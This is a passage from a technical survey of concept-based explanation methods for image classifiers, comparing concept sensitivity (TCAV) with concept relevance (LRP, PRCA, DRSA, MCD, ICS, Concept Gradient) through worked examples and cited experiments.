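Chormai and colleagues tested PRCA by keeping only one direction of the activation and passing its relevance back to the pixels. They then removed patches of the picture, starting with the most relevant, and measured how quickly the class's output fell. The table shows the area under the resulting curve when relevance is computed with LRP. A lower area is better.

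| Part of the activation kept | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| A random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| The most relevant channel | 7.67 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| The first PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| The first PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

PRCA did best among the single directions in each network, though in ResNet18 its lead over PCA is well within the margin of error. In VGG16, a single PRCA direction did better than the whole activation. Chormai and colleagues think this is because the full heatmap also contains signals against the class, which hide some mildly relevant features.

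### Separating several strategies

One direction may combine several reasons for a prediction. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the activation space into K perpendicular subspaces, each with several dimensions, with the aim of giving each a different role. A subspace's relevance is the sum of (v·a)(v·c) over its axes v, and DRSA uses only the positive part of this sum, R⁺.

The objective uses a generalised mean, Mₚ(x) = (average of xᵖ)^(1/p). DRSA takes M₂ over the data and then M₀.₅ over the subspaces:

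maximise M₀.₅ over subspaces k of [M₂ over data points n of R⁺ₖₙ].

M₂ is higher when a subspace is very relevant in some places and irrelevant elsewhere. Relevances of 4 and 0 give 2.83, while 2 and 2 give 2. M₀.₅ is higher when relevance is spread evenly, which prevents one subspace from having all the relevance. For the same two pairs, it gives 1 and 2. No formula gives the solution, so Chormai and colleagues start from a random rotation, improve it in small steps, and keep the best of three runs.

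Using four subspaces, DRSA separated the court, the players' outfits, the faces and the ball for the class "basketball" in VGG16. The researchers chose these names after looking at the heatmaps.

A repeat of the patch test used four subspaces and removed the most relevant patches for each one in parallel. In VGG16, DRSA scored 2.81, compared with 4.07 for four random subspaces (lower scores are better). A version that used the activation instead of the context vector scored 3.20, so taking the output's response into account helped. In NFNet-F0, both versions scored 1.96.

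DRSA also found a known fault in VGG16, which recognises cartons partly by the Chinese watermarks on many of the training pictures. One of the four subspaces responded to the watermark. When the researchers added watermarks to a quarter of the pictures of other objects, such as crates and envelopes, accuracy on a five-class test fell from about 82% to 76%. They then subtracted the watermark subspace's relevance from the carton logit, but only the part above its average for cartons, because the subspace also contained some legitimate evidence. This raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for retraining the last layer on pictures with added watermarks.

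Chormai and colleagues compared distributions of relevance to go from single pictures to classes. They ran DRSA with eight subspaces on six kinds of butterfly, and matched a subspace to a class if the 75th percentile of the subspace's relevance for that class exceeded the 85th percentile for all the butterflies. A subspace for white dots matched both the monarch and the admiral, while others matched a single kind. Unlike a TCAV score, this comparison uses the size of each picture's score.

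### Concepts that are not perpendicular

The directions in PRCA and DRSA are perpendicular by design, but CAVs for real concepts often overlap, as the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" showed. If a researcher applies (v·a)(v·g) to each of two overlapping CAVs, the overlap is counted twice.

The earlier example of stripes and brightness shows how large the error can be. The layer's activation is (s + d, d), where s is the strength of the stripes and d is the brightness. The logit is 2a₁ − a₂ = 2(s + d) − d = 2s + d. A picture with s = 1 and d = 2 has activation (3, 2) and a logit of 4, to which stripes and brightness each contribute 2.

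Adding stripes moves the activation along (1, 0), and adding brightness moves it along (1, 1). Scaled to length 1, these pattern directions have relevances of 6 and 2.5, which add up to 8.5, although the logit is 4. Using the filter direction for stripes, (1, −1), gives a relevance of 1.5. All of these figures are wrong because the same vector is used to measure how much of the concept is present and to determine how the output responds to it.

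The remedy is to use a separate direction for each job:

R = (w·a)(p·g).

Here w is the concept's filter direction and p is its pattern direction, scaled so that w·p = 1. For stripes, w = (1, −1) and p = (1, 0), so the relevance is 1 × 2 = 2. For brightness, w = (0, 1) and p = (1, 1), so the relevance is 2 × 1 = 2. Both values are correct, and they add up to the logit.

They add up because each filter gives 0 for the other concept's pattern. Given a list of filters, a researcher can compute matching directions p with this property using the pseudo-inverse, a standard matrix operation. Chormai and colleagues used it to score concept vectors from an earlier method that takes the weights of linear classifiers. Whatever lies outside all the concepts goes into a remainder. They note that when the context vector points the same way as the activation, perpendicular directions guarantee that no concept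 has negative relevance, but overlapping directions do not.

The pseudo-inverse corrects only for concepts on the list. If the list contains only the stripe filter, the matching direction is (0.5, −0.5), and the relevance is 1.5 again. Adding the brightness filter changes it to 2. The relevance of stripes depends on which other concepts the researcher includes. The researcher can instead estimate both vectors from data, using a classifier for the filter w and the difference of means that Pahde and colleagues recommend for the pattern p. That doesn't require a complete list, but the relevances of several concepts may not add up.

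### Dividing the output among concept subspaces

In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) divide the activation itself and allow concepts to overlap and have more than one dimension. They argue that nothing in a network would make related concepts, such as different parts of an animal, perpendicular.

MCD collects the activation vectors at many grid positions and groups them with sparse subspace clustering, which looks for vectors that are linear combinations of a few others in the same group. PCA then finds the main axes of each group, and these axes span the concept's subspace. One more subspace, perpendicular to all the concept subspaces, covers the remaining directions.

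A new activation then splits into one part per concept, a = a¹ + a² + …, including the leftover part. Vielhaben and colleagues use the last hidden layer, where the logit is w·a + b, with w now standing for the class's weights. The relevance of concept l is

rˡ = w·aˡ,

and the relevances add up to the logit minus the constant b. This is the two-direction formula again, extended to concepts with several dimensions. Nobody has to choose an LRP rule, since the remaining step is linear and the gradient is always w. The relevance still varies from picture to picture, unlike the concept sensitivity at this layer.

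The relevance scores are meaningful only if each activation splits into concept components in exactly one way. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that any two concept subspaces overlap only at zero, but this doesn't guarantee a unique split when there are three or more concepts. For example, any two of the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) meet this condition, yet the activation (2, 2) could be twice the third direction or the sum of twice each of the other two. A unique split requires that no nonzero vector in one concept's subspace be a sum of vectors from the others.

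Adding up to the logit is also a weak test of concept quality. Random subspaces would pass it, because the leftover part includes whatever they miss. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also measure completeness, the fraction of the prediction that the concepts cover without the leftover part. They report that MCD reaches a given level of completeness with far fewer concepts than methods that use single directions. This is partly because a concept with ten dimensions can cover more than a concept with one.

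A complete set of concepts also doesn't necessarily make sense to people. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues showed 41 people a picture with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts it belonged to. With concepts from MCD, people chose correctly 31% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Participants found many of the concepts recognisable individually but had trouble telling them apart. Grobrügge and colleagues kept MCD's way of calculating relevance but used a separate network to outline objects and their parts, and formed the concepts from those outlines. This raised accuracy to 70%.

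### Multiplying a CAV by the unit relevances

A researcher who already has code for TCAV might replace the gradient with r, the list of unit relevances, which gives v·r. This is easy to do, even by accident. LXT, a software library for LRP, replaces the usual gradients with LRP scores during the backward pass, according to its documentation (*Latent Feature Attribution*). Code that multiplies "the gradient" by a CAV would then compute v·r without any warning.

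In the two-unit example, the activation (1, 3) has unit relevances r = (2, −3). The dot product of r with v is 0.8 × 2 + (−0.6) × (−3) = 3.4, and with u it is −1.2. These add up to 2.2, but the logit is −1. The concept relevance of v is −2.2, so v·r has the wrong sign and size. For the activation (3, 1), v·r is 5.4, which is more than the logit of 5.

The dot product v·r also depends on the axes used to describe the layer. Suppose we write the same activations with v and u as the axes. The activation (1, 3) becomes (−1, 3), the gradient becomes (2.2, 0.4), and the relevances along the new axes are −2.2 and 1.2. The CAV is now (1, 0), so v·r is −2.2 instead of 3.4. The picture, the concept, the logit, the sensitivity (2.2) and the concept relevance (−2.2) are all unchanged.

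Writing out the sums shows where the difference comes from:

v·r = Σᵢ vᵢaᵢcᵢ, but (v·a)(v·c) = (Σᵢ vᵢaᵢ)(Σᵢ vᵢcᵢ).

Rotating the axes doesn't change the concept relevance, because it is a product of two dot products. A rotation generally does change the sum on the left, which adds up a product of three numbers for each unit. A network's units are not arbitrary axes, since the ReLU acts on each one separately. That is a good reason to study individual units, but it doesn't make v·r a share of the output. The two calculations agree when the CAV lies along a single unit.

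At most, v·r measures whether units with positive weights in the CAV tend to have positive relevance and units with negative weights tend to have negative relevance. To get the concept's share of the relevance instead, the researcher can divide each active unit's relevance by its activation, which recovers the context vector c, and then compute (v·a)(v·c).

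## Sensitivity and contribution: why the two tests answer different questions

In its simplest form, concept relevance is the concept sensitivity, v·g, multiplied by v·a, which is how far the picture's activation lies along the CAV. Sensitivity measures how the output would change if there were slightly more of the concept, while the product estimates how much of the current output is due to the concept as present in the picture.

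| | Concept sensitivity | Concept relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest formula | v·g | (v·a)(v·g) |
| Units | Output per unit of distance along the CAV | Output |
| Effect of the activation's size | Only through changes in the gradient | Multiplies the score |
| Reference point | None | Required, often zero |

The two scores have different units, so rescaling a layer affects them differently. Suppose we double every activation in one layer and halve every weight leading out of it. The network's outputs stay the same, but the concept sensitivity at that layer halves. The relevance doesn't change, because v·a doubles and offsets the halved sensitivity.

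The contrast is clearest at the last layer before the logits, where the final step is linear, so every picture has the same sensitivity. In the earlier example, with class weights w = (4, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is always 1.6. A zebra picture with activation (3, 1) has a concept relevance of 2.6 × 1.6 = 4.16, while one with activation (1, 0.5) has a relevance of 1 × 1.6 = 1.6. All the variation in relevance at this layer comes from v·a, the amount of the concept that the CAV detects.

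*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) draws the same distinction for networks used in climate science. Its example is the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point (0, 0). The slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the output is sensitive only to x₁. But sin(0) is 0 and cos(0) is 1, so the whole output comes from the term containing x₂.

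This credits x₂ with the entire cosine term, including its value at x₂ = 0. Measuring the contribution of x₂ as a change from x₂ = 0 would give 0, since x₂ is already 0. The slopes would be the same under both measures.

### A comparison using the Lorenz equations

In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) measured how much the two kinds of score differ on the Lorenz-63 system, whose equations are known. The system began as a simplified model of convection in a fluid and has three equations for three variables, x, y and z. Its state moves around two lobes shaped like a butterfly's wings. Near the centre, a small change in the state can determine which lobe it enters next.

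They trained a small ReLU network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). Then they computed three sets of reference values from the equations, without using the network:

- the derivative of the true forecast with respect to each starting value, to compare with the network's gradients;
- that derivative multiplied by the starting value, to compare with gradient times input and LRP;
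- the derivative averaged along a path from a reference state and multiplied by the distance travelled, to compare with integrated gradients and Shapley values (which average an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs).

The gradients are largest near the centre of the butterfly, where small changes in x and y matter most. But x and y are close to zero there, so gradient times input gives them low scores. The two methods therefore disagree about whether x and y are important, even for the same state and the same network.

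Across 500 states, the signed correlation between the sensitivity scores and the group of scores that includes gradient times input and LRP was between −0.08 and 0.02. Ignoring the signs raised it to 0.35 at most. The signed correlation is near zero partly because the equations are symmetric. Every state (x, y, z) has a mirror state (−x, −y, z), where raising x has the same effect on the future value of x but the contribution of x has the opposite sign. These pairs cancel out, so the signed correlation would probably be higher in a less symmetric system.

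Each kind of method agreed best with the reference built for it. Excluding the positive-only LRP rule, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. Gradient times input correlated at 0.95 with the epsilon and gamma versions of LRP, but at only 0.68 with the version that used the positive-only rule in one layer.

The network's scores agreed least with the physics in the stable lobes, where its forecasts were most accurate. The explanation methods may not be at fault, because errors grow slowly in the lobes and a network can forecast well there even if it has learned the wrong derivatives. An accurate explanation of such a network would disagree with the physics.

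### When slightly more of the concept changes nothing

A network can rely on a concept without being sensitive to any more of it. Suppose a₁ measures how striped an animal is, and the rest of the network computes

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − a₁).

The output rises with a₁ until a₁ reaches 1, then stays at 1, which is called saturation. At a₁ = 2 the gradient is 0, so slightly more stripes would not change the output, but removing the stripes altogether would lower it from 1 to 0.

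LRP doesn't solve this problem. At a₁ = 2, the hidden unit ReLU(1 − a₁) is 0, and the whole output comes from the output bias of 1. The basic rule therefore assigns all the relevance to the bias and none to the hidden unit, so a₁ receives none either. The epsilon, gamma and positive-only rules give the same result, because they also assign no relevance to an inactive unit.

Integrated gradients does assign a contribution to the stripes. Along the path from a₁ = 0, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1.

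| a₁ | Output | Gradient | Basic LRP | Integrated gradients from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The relevance from LRP falls from 0.9 to 0 as the animal becomes slightly more striped, even though the output rises. The stripes would keep their relevance if the network saturated through tanh, because basic LRP passes back more through tanh than the gradient does. But most image networks use ReLU or similar functions, so a researcher can't assume that a relevance test will detect a saturated concept.

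A gradient of 0 means that slightly more stripes would not change the output, but it doesn't show that the stripes played no part. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) raises the related concern that a high directional derivative in TCAV doesn't show whether adding the concept would raise a probability from 0.1 to 0.9 or only from 0.9 to 0.92.

### Choosing what counts as "absent"

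A contribution is the difference between the actual output and the output at some reference point. Let c be the amount of a concept along the CAV, and suppose the logit is 2c + 4. For a zebra image with c = 3, the logit is 10. The table shows the concept's contribution for three possible reference points.

| Reference | c at the reference | Contribution | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero activation | 0 | 6 | 2 |
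| Average picture without the concept | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Average zebra | 3.5 | −1 | 2 |

All three contributions are correct. The last is negative because this zebra is less striped than most. The formula (v·a)(v·g) uses zero as its baseline, which is convenient but may not correspond to any picture without stripes. The Lorenz system, for example, never visits the state (0, 0, 0) in its long-run motion.

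Mamalakis and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a network that judged whether circular or square frames covered more of an image. Frame pixels had the value 1 and background pixels 0. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate, so neither the predictions nor the gradients changed. But gradient times input, integrated gradients from an all-zero image, and most LRP rules now gave the frames no relevance and highlighted the pixels around their edges.

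After the shift, the frame pixels were 0 and the background was −1. An all-zero image, which used to be an empty background, was now filled with frame pixels, and the scores measured the difference from that image.

The same thing can happen at a hidden layer. In the example above, adding 5 to c and subtracting 10 from the constant leaves every logit unchanged, since 2(c + 5) − 6 = 2c + 4. The concept's contribution to the zebra's logit, measured from zero, still rises from 6 to 16.

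Being able to choose the reference can also be useful. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Mamalakis's group, in which a network estimated the global average temperature from a map of local temperatures. The tropics and subtropics contributed most to the estimate for 2022 when the reference was a map of zeros. When it was the average map for 1850–1880, the land and the mid-latitude oceans contributed most, because they accounted for the warming since then. A researcher who reports a concept's contribution should therefore report the reference too, such as the average picture without the concept.

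### Taking a larger step

One way to go beyond the gradient is to move the activation a finite distance ε along the CAV and measure the change in the logit:

Δ = h(a + εv) − h(a).

Kim and colleagues' 2017 version of the test used a whole CAV as its finite step. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) returned to finite steps with Robust Concept Activation Vectors, which measures a concept's effect on single predictions and on the model as a whole.

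The length of the step determines what Δ measures. For a tiny step of length ε, Δ divided by ε is the concept sensitivity. A backward step of length v·a removes the activation's component along the CAV, so the drop in the logit measures the concept's contribution relative to zero.

In the saturating example, the sensitivity at a₁ = 0.9 is 1, but adding one unit of stripes raises the output by only 0.1. At a₁ = 2, removing one unit has no effect, while removing two lowers the output by 1. A finite step can therefore detect saturation if it is long enough. But a long step may produce an activation unlike any produced by a real picture, and we may learn little about real pictures from the network's response to it.

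### Averaging the gradient along a path

Schrouff and colleagues combined CAVs with integrated gradients. Their score, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), is

ICS = [v·(a − a′)] × [average of v·g on the straight line from a′ to a],

where a′ is the activation at the reference point. This is the concept relevance formula with two changes: it measures the amount of the concept from a′ instead of zero, and it uses the average gradient on the way. Despite its name, ICS measures a contribution. They apply it to the predicted probability and average it over pictures to get a score for a whole class.

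They considered several reference points, including a black image, a white image, and the picture's own activation with a fixed amount of the concept removed, a′ = a − λv. In the last case, v·(a − a′) is λ, and the average slope is the change in output divided by λ. The two factors of λ cancel, leaving

ICS = h(a) − h(a′),

which is the effect of a finite step. No integral is needed.

The method's main test used pictures of red or green bars that were either horizontal or vertical. A network learned to identify the orientation with 100% test accuracy. Colour carried no information about the answer, but the network's activations still encoded it, and TCAV found it significant in two of the three layers. ICS gave colour a score close to 0, and orientation a score of about +50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones.

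For the class "basketball" in a network trained on ImageNet, TCAV gave scores of 1 to the ball, hoop, floor and jersey, 0.91 to race and 0.85 to gender. ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, and its scores for race and gender were no different from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. This suggests that race and gender didn't contribute much to the class, though Schrouff and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove the network is unbiased.

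ICS depends more on an accurate CAV than the sensitivity does. Reducing the number of training pictures per dimension from 30 to 0.1 narrowed the gap between ICS scores for relevant and irrelevant concepts from 45% to 15%. One likely reason is that the formula uses v twice. If an estimated CAV has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the right direction, and the rest of it is unrelated to the network's behaviour, both factors shrink to a fifth of their proper size and the score shrinks to a twenty-fifth. The sensitivity shrinks only to a fifth and keeps its sign.

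The choice of reference can also remove the concept from the score. For the last layer of a two-class network, with a reference point where the predicted probability is 0.5, Schrouff and colleagues derive

ICS = (v·w / |w|)² × (p − 0.5),

where p is the predicted probability. If v·w/|w| is 0.6, the concept scores 0.144 for a picture with p = 0.9 and 0.072 for one with p = 0.7. The amount of the concept in the picture does not appear in the formula. The reference it implies is the nearest point on the decision boundary, so the path to any picture runs along w, and every concept receives a fixed share of the network's confidence.

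In a user study, 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners guessed whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". They were right 69% of the time without explanations, 65% with scores for the class as a whole, and 82% when they also saw ICS scores for each picture. Some of this gain may come from the scores revealing the answer, because ICS tends to be close to zero when the predicted probability is close to zero. For example, every concept scored zero for a picture of a donkey–zebra cross that the network didn't label "zebra".

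*Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (Obadic, Levering and colleagues, 2024) uses integrated gradients within TCAV but keeps the count of positive scores. It applies this method to networks that estimate household income in Paris and liveability in Dutch cities from aerial photographs. Averaging gradients reduces the dependence on a single gradient, but the count still doesn't measure the size of the effect.

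### Masking contributions by where the concept appears

*Visual-TCAV* also uses integrated gradients, but computes them for each unit separately and then selects the units and positions that match the concept. Its score is

attribution = Σ over positions [M × Σₖ pₖ rₖ].

Here rₖ is the contribution of pattern k at a given position, measured relative to an all-zero activation. The weight pₖ, from 0 to 1, reflects how strongly the CAV points towards that pattern, and M, also from 0 to 1, measures how strongly the concept appears at that position.

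The inner sum is a version of v·r, the dot product of a CAV with the unit relevances, so it depends on the network's units. The weights never exceed 1, and in networks with several classes the method keeps only positive contributions, so no single concept can receive more than the total. But two concepts that involve the same units can both receive credit for them, and the method cannot show that a concept counted against a class.

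The method was tested on five networks trained to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. Depending on the network, 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training pictures carried a coloured tag with the letter of the right class. The networks were then shown pictures with the wrong tags, and more mistakes meant greater reliance on the tags.

As the share of tagged training pictures rose, accuracy on the wrongly tagged pictures fell, and so did the contributions of the cucumbers and zebras. But the TCAV scores for these objects were nearly the same in the first four networks. All four still recognised untagged objects with at least 95% accuracy, so they remained sensitive to them. TCAV correctly detected this sensitivity but did not show that the objects had become less important relative to the tags.

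*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula, with LRP relevances in place of integrated gradients. It also finds the concepts automatically. A language model generates visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model outlines them in photographs. Each CAV is the difference between the mean activation for outlined regions that show the attribute and the mean for regions that show other attributes.

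ConEx then weights each concept by the effect of blanking out the regions where it appears:

weight = (p − p without those regions) / p,

where p is the predicted probability of the class. The final heatmap adds up the weighted maps of all the concepts, so it combines LRP relevance with the measured effect of a removal. Blanking a region removes everything in it, however. The weight for "yellow beak" may owe as much to the beak's shape as to its colour.

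In one test, Elisha and colleagues restored an image's pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the class's probability recovered. ConEx scored 59.2 with LRP and 58.7 with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap method. Grad-CAM alone scored 54.9. The choice between LRP and gradients therefore mattered less than ConEx's concept maps and weights. The test also evaluates only the combined heatmap, so a good result doesn't confirm the contribution of any single concept.

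### Sensitivity to a concept that is not a straight line

The methods above all represent a concept by a fixed direction. In *Concept Gradient*, Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) replace the CAV with a possibly nonlinear function c(a) that predicts the amount of the concept from the activation. In practice, they copy the network and retrain its upper layers to predict the concept.

With a single unit, the sensitivity to the concept follows from the chain rule. If raising the unit by 1 raises the output by 6 and the concept by 2, the output rises by 3 per unit of concept. With many units, let q be the gradient of c. The formula becomes

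Concept Gradient = (q·g) / (q·q).

For a linear concept, q is the classifier's weight vector, so the result has the same sign as the ordinary concept sensitivity. However, it is measured in output per unit of concept rather than per unit of distance in the activation space.

Bai and colleagues show why the choice of units can matter. Suppose two concepts are c₀ = 100a₀ and c₁ = a₁, and the output is 10a₀ + a₁. Raising c₀ by 1 raises the output by 0.1, while raising c₁ by 1 raises it by 1. Concept Gradient gives these values. CAVs of length 1 give sensitivities of 10 and 1, which reverses the ranking. In the trained networks they studied, changing the units made almost no difference.

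When concepts overlap, the effect of adding "slightly more of the concept" also depends on what stays fixed. In another of their examples, the output is a₀ + a₁ and the concepts are c₀ = a₀ and c₁ = a₀ + 0.1a₁. Treated separately, the concepts have gradients of 1 and about 1.09. Treated jointly, they have gradients of −9 and 10. The first is negative because raising c₀ while holding c₁ fixed requires lowering a₁ by ten times as much.

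The joint version is the factor p·g in the two-direction formula for overlapping concepts, R = (w·a)(p·g). Multiplying it by the amount of a concept, w·a, gives that concept's contribution, R.

In a simulation with known derivatives, Concept Gradient had a mean squared error of 0.0036, compared with 0.035 to 0.066 for CAVs at different layers. Some of the CAVs' error may arise because their sensitivities are in different units from the true derivatives.

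Bai and colleagues also ranked 112 attributes of birds, such as bill shape and eye colour, by their importance to three image networks. They then measured the share of a bird's labelled attributes that ranked in the top 30. This share was about 98% for Concept Gradient and between 61% and 73% for TCAV. For the joint version it was 31%, slightly above the 27% expected from a random ranking.

A method scores well on this test if it ranks the attributes a bird has above those it lacks. A detector that did not use the classifier's output could also do well, so the high score supports the claim that the concept functions are accurate more than the claim that the network uses those attributes to recognise birds.

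## What a positive or negative score means

Concept sensitivity is positive when the angle between the CAV and the gradient is less than 90 degrees and negative when it is more, as Li notes in *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on TCAV. Concept relevance multiplies v·g by v·a, so its sign also depends on the picture's activation. The two scores can therefore have opposite signs for the same concept in the same picture.

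### Four combinations of signs

In the earlier two-unit example, where the CAV is v = (0.8, −0.6), suppose the concept is "striped" and the logit 2a₁ − a₂ is for "zebra". This logit's sensitivity to stripes is 2.2. A "horse" class with the logit −2a₁ + a₂ has a sensitivity of −2.2. Two pictures, with activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), then give every combination of signs for the sensitivity and the logit.

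| Class | Activation | v·a | v·g | Relevance | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (3, 1) | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.96 | Stripes are present and raise the logit |
| Horse | (3, 1) | 1.8 | −2.2 | −3.96 | Stripes are present and lower the logit |
| Zebra | (1, 3) | −1 | 2.2 | −2.2 | Stripes are lacking, which lowers the logit |
| Horse | (1, 3) | −1 | −2.2 | 2.2 | Stripes are lacking, which raises the logit |

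The zebra logit's relevance of −2.2 at (1, 3) is the easiest score to misread. It is negative because the picture lies at −1 along the CAV, on the "absent" side of zero. More stripes would raise the logit, and moving the picture up to zero would add 2.2 to it. The negative score therefore doesn't mean that stripes count against "zebra".

The horse logit at (1, 3) has a positive relevance for a concept that the picture lacks. This could explain why Furby and colleagues found positive relevance for absent concepts in bird models, if those models represent an absent concept with a negative number.

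The labels "present" and "lacking" in the table depend on using zero as the reference point. If pictures without stripes have an average v·a of −3, a picture at −1 is more striped than a typical picture without stripes, and its stripes contribute (−1 + 3) × 2.2 = 4.4 to the zebra logit. Before interpreting a negative relevance, a researcher should check where pictures with and without the concept lie along the CAV.

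### Reversing the vector

Reversing the CAV gives (−0.8, 0.6), which points towards "not striped". For the zebra logit at (1, 3), v·a changes from −1 to 1 and v·g from 2.2 to −2.2. The relevance is still −2.2, because both factors change sign. But a TCAV score of 0.9 becomes 0.1 if no sensitivity is exactly zero.

Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, built such a pair of vectors for handwritten digits. They used linear regression instead of a classifier, so that one vector pointed towards more black pixels and the other towards more white pixels. The two counts always add up to the same total, so the vectors should point in opposite directions, and they were 180 degrees apart. A gradient test gives these vectors opposite sensitivities, but the formula (v·a)(v·g) would give them the same relevance in every picture.

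Reversing a CAV doesn't change its relevance, which makes the score ambiguous when the CAV contrasts two groups. Suppose a CAV that points from pictures of men towards pictures of women has a relevance of 0.8 for the class "doctor". The reversed CAV, which points towards "male", has the same relevance. You can't tell from the relevance alone whether the picture shows a woman and female features raise the "doctor" score, or it shows a man and male features raise it. Reporting v·a and v·g separately removes the ambiguity.

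### TCAV scores near 0, 0.5 and 1

A TCAV score near 1 means that adding a little of the concept would raise the logit for almost every picture tested, not that the pictures contain the concept. If adding stripes to any horse would raise the zebra logit, "striped" scores 1 for that logit even on a set of plain brown horses. Li interprets a score of 0.8 to mean that the concept "positively influenced" 80% of the zebra predictions. This suggests that the concept contributed to predictions the network has already made, but the score is only the share of pictures for which the logit's slope in the concept's direction is positive.

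A score near 0 can mean that the concept lowers the logit for almost every picture or that it has no effect, because the score counts a sensitivity of exactly zero as if it were negative. Counting the negative sensitivities as well would distinguish the two cases.

A score near 0.5 can mean that the concept has minimal influence, as Pahde and colleagues interpret it, or that it has strong effects in opposite directions on different inputs. For example, "yellow" might raise the logit for "bus" in pictures of school buses and lower it in pictures of red double-deckers. Sensitivities of 5, 5, −5 and −5 give a score of 0.5, and so do 0.01, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.01, but the average absolute sensitivity is 5 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

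Nor does a concept that the network ignores always score 0.5: with an exact CAV, the green background in the earlier example scored 0.

Scores far from 0.5 can also be less informative than they appear. In *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI*, De la Brosse, Garreau and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict from drone images whether stoneflies and caddisflies are present at a site, then tested 15 landscape concepts, such as woodland and roads. In a version of ResNet50 trained on stoneflies, 13 of the 15 concepts scored either 0.90 or 0.10 for the class "present" and either 0.25 or 0.75 for the class "absent".

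One likely explanation is that the gradients for almost all the pictures lie along a single line, some pointing one way and the rest the other. Any CAV would then point in roughly the same direction as the gradients for either 90% of the "present" pictures or the other 10%. If so, the score of 0.90 for both woodland and hedgerows would show only that their CAVs fall on the same side, not that the two concepts matter equally.

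### A CAV that also changes something else

A sign can be wrong because the CAV moves the activation in the wrong direction. In the earlier example of stripes and brightness, the pattern direction for stripes is (1, 0) and the filter direction is (1, −1). Suppose the gradient of the logit is g = (1, 2). The sensitivities, before scaling the vectors to length 1, are

pattern: (1, 0)·(1, 2) = 1

filter: (1, −1)·(1, 2) = −1.

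Adding only stripes raises the logit, so the pattern gives the correct sign. A step along the filter adds two units of stripes but removes one unit of brightness. The stripes raise the logit by 2 and the lost brightness lowers it by 3, for a net change of −1. Scaling the filter to length 1 changes this to about −0.71 but does not correct the sign.

Pahde and colleagues found the same error with their cartoon birds. A single body part determines each bird's species, so a network has to use that part. For some birds defined by their wings, the CAV from a linear classifier gave VGG16 a negative sensitivity to "wing". In a map of the products vᵢgᵢ across the picture, scattered negative values outweighed the positive ones. The pattern-CAV gave the correct, positive sign, and its map highlighted the wing.

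The results for all the species were summarised as |TCAV − 0.5|. Pattern-CAVs reached the maximum of 0.5 in all three networks, while CAVs from classifiers did so only in ResNet18. But this summary ignores the sign, so a method that gave a TCAV score of 0 for every part the network relies on would also reach the maximum.

### Raising a logit or raising a probability

A concept can raise the zebra logit without making "zebra" more likely, because it may raise another class's logit by more. The test result therefore depends on which output the software differentiates.

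Kim and colleagues defined the sensitivity using the logit. According to the documentation for PyTorch Concepts' *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score*, however, the official TCAV code differentiates the cross-entropy loss. For one picture, this loss is −log pₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of the class being tested. The probability depends on every logit, so the slope of log pₖ along the CAV is

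Sₖ − Σⱼ pⱼSⱼ,

where Sⱼ is the sensitivity of class j's logit. The sum is the average sensitivity over all the classes, weighted by their probabilities. The loss version therefore tests whether the concept raises the logit for the class by more than this average.

Suppose the sensitivity to stripes is 0.5 for "zebra" and 2 for "tiger", and the network gives each class a probability of 0.5. The probability-weighted average of the sensitivities is 1.25, so the slope of the log-probability of "zebra" is 0.5 − 1.25 = −0.75. More stripes would raise the zebra logit but make "zebra" less likely.

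The sign can also depend on which other class the network assigns a high probability. If we add a "cucumber" class with a sensitivity of −3, and the network assigns a picture probability 1/2 each for zebra and cucumber, the weighted average is −1.25 and the slope is 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75. Stripes help the network distinguish zebras from cucumbers but not from tigers. A TCAV score based on the loss therefore depends on the mix of pictures, even if all the logit sensitivities are constant.

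Either version can be useful. The logit isolates one class's output, while the loss measures whether the concept makes the class more likely than its competitors. The documentation for Xplique, another software library, mixes the two by defining the sensitivity with the logit but describing a positive value as an increase in the class's probability.

Using the loss also reverses the sign of the gradient, because the loss falls as the probability rises. According to a comment in Kim's code, quoted in the forum thread *Gradient of activation arrays*, the gradient points towards a lower probability. The code therefore counts a concept as positive when its dot product with the gradient is negative. If a programmer replaces the loss with the logit but keeps that rule, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.1.

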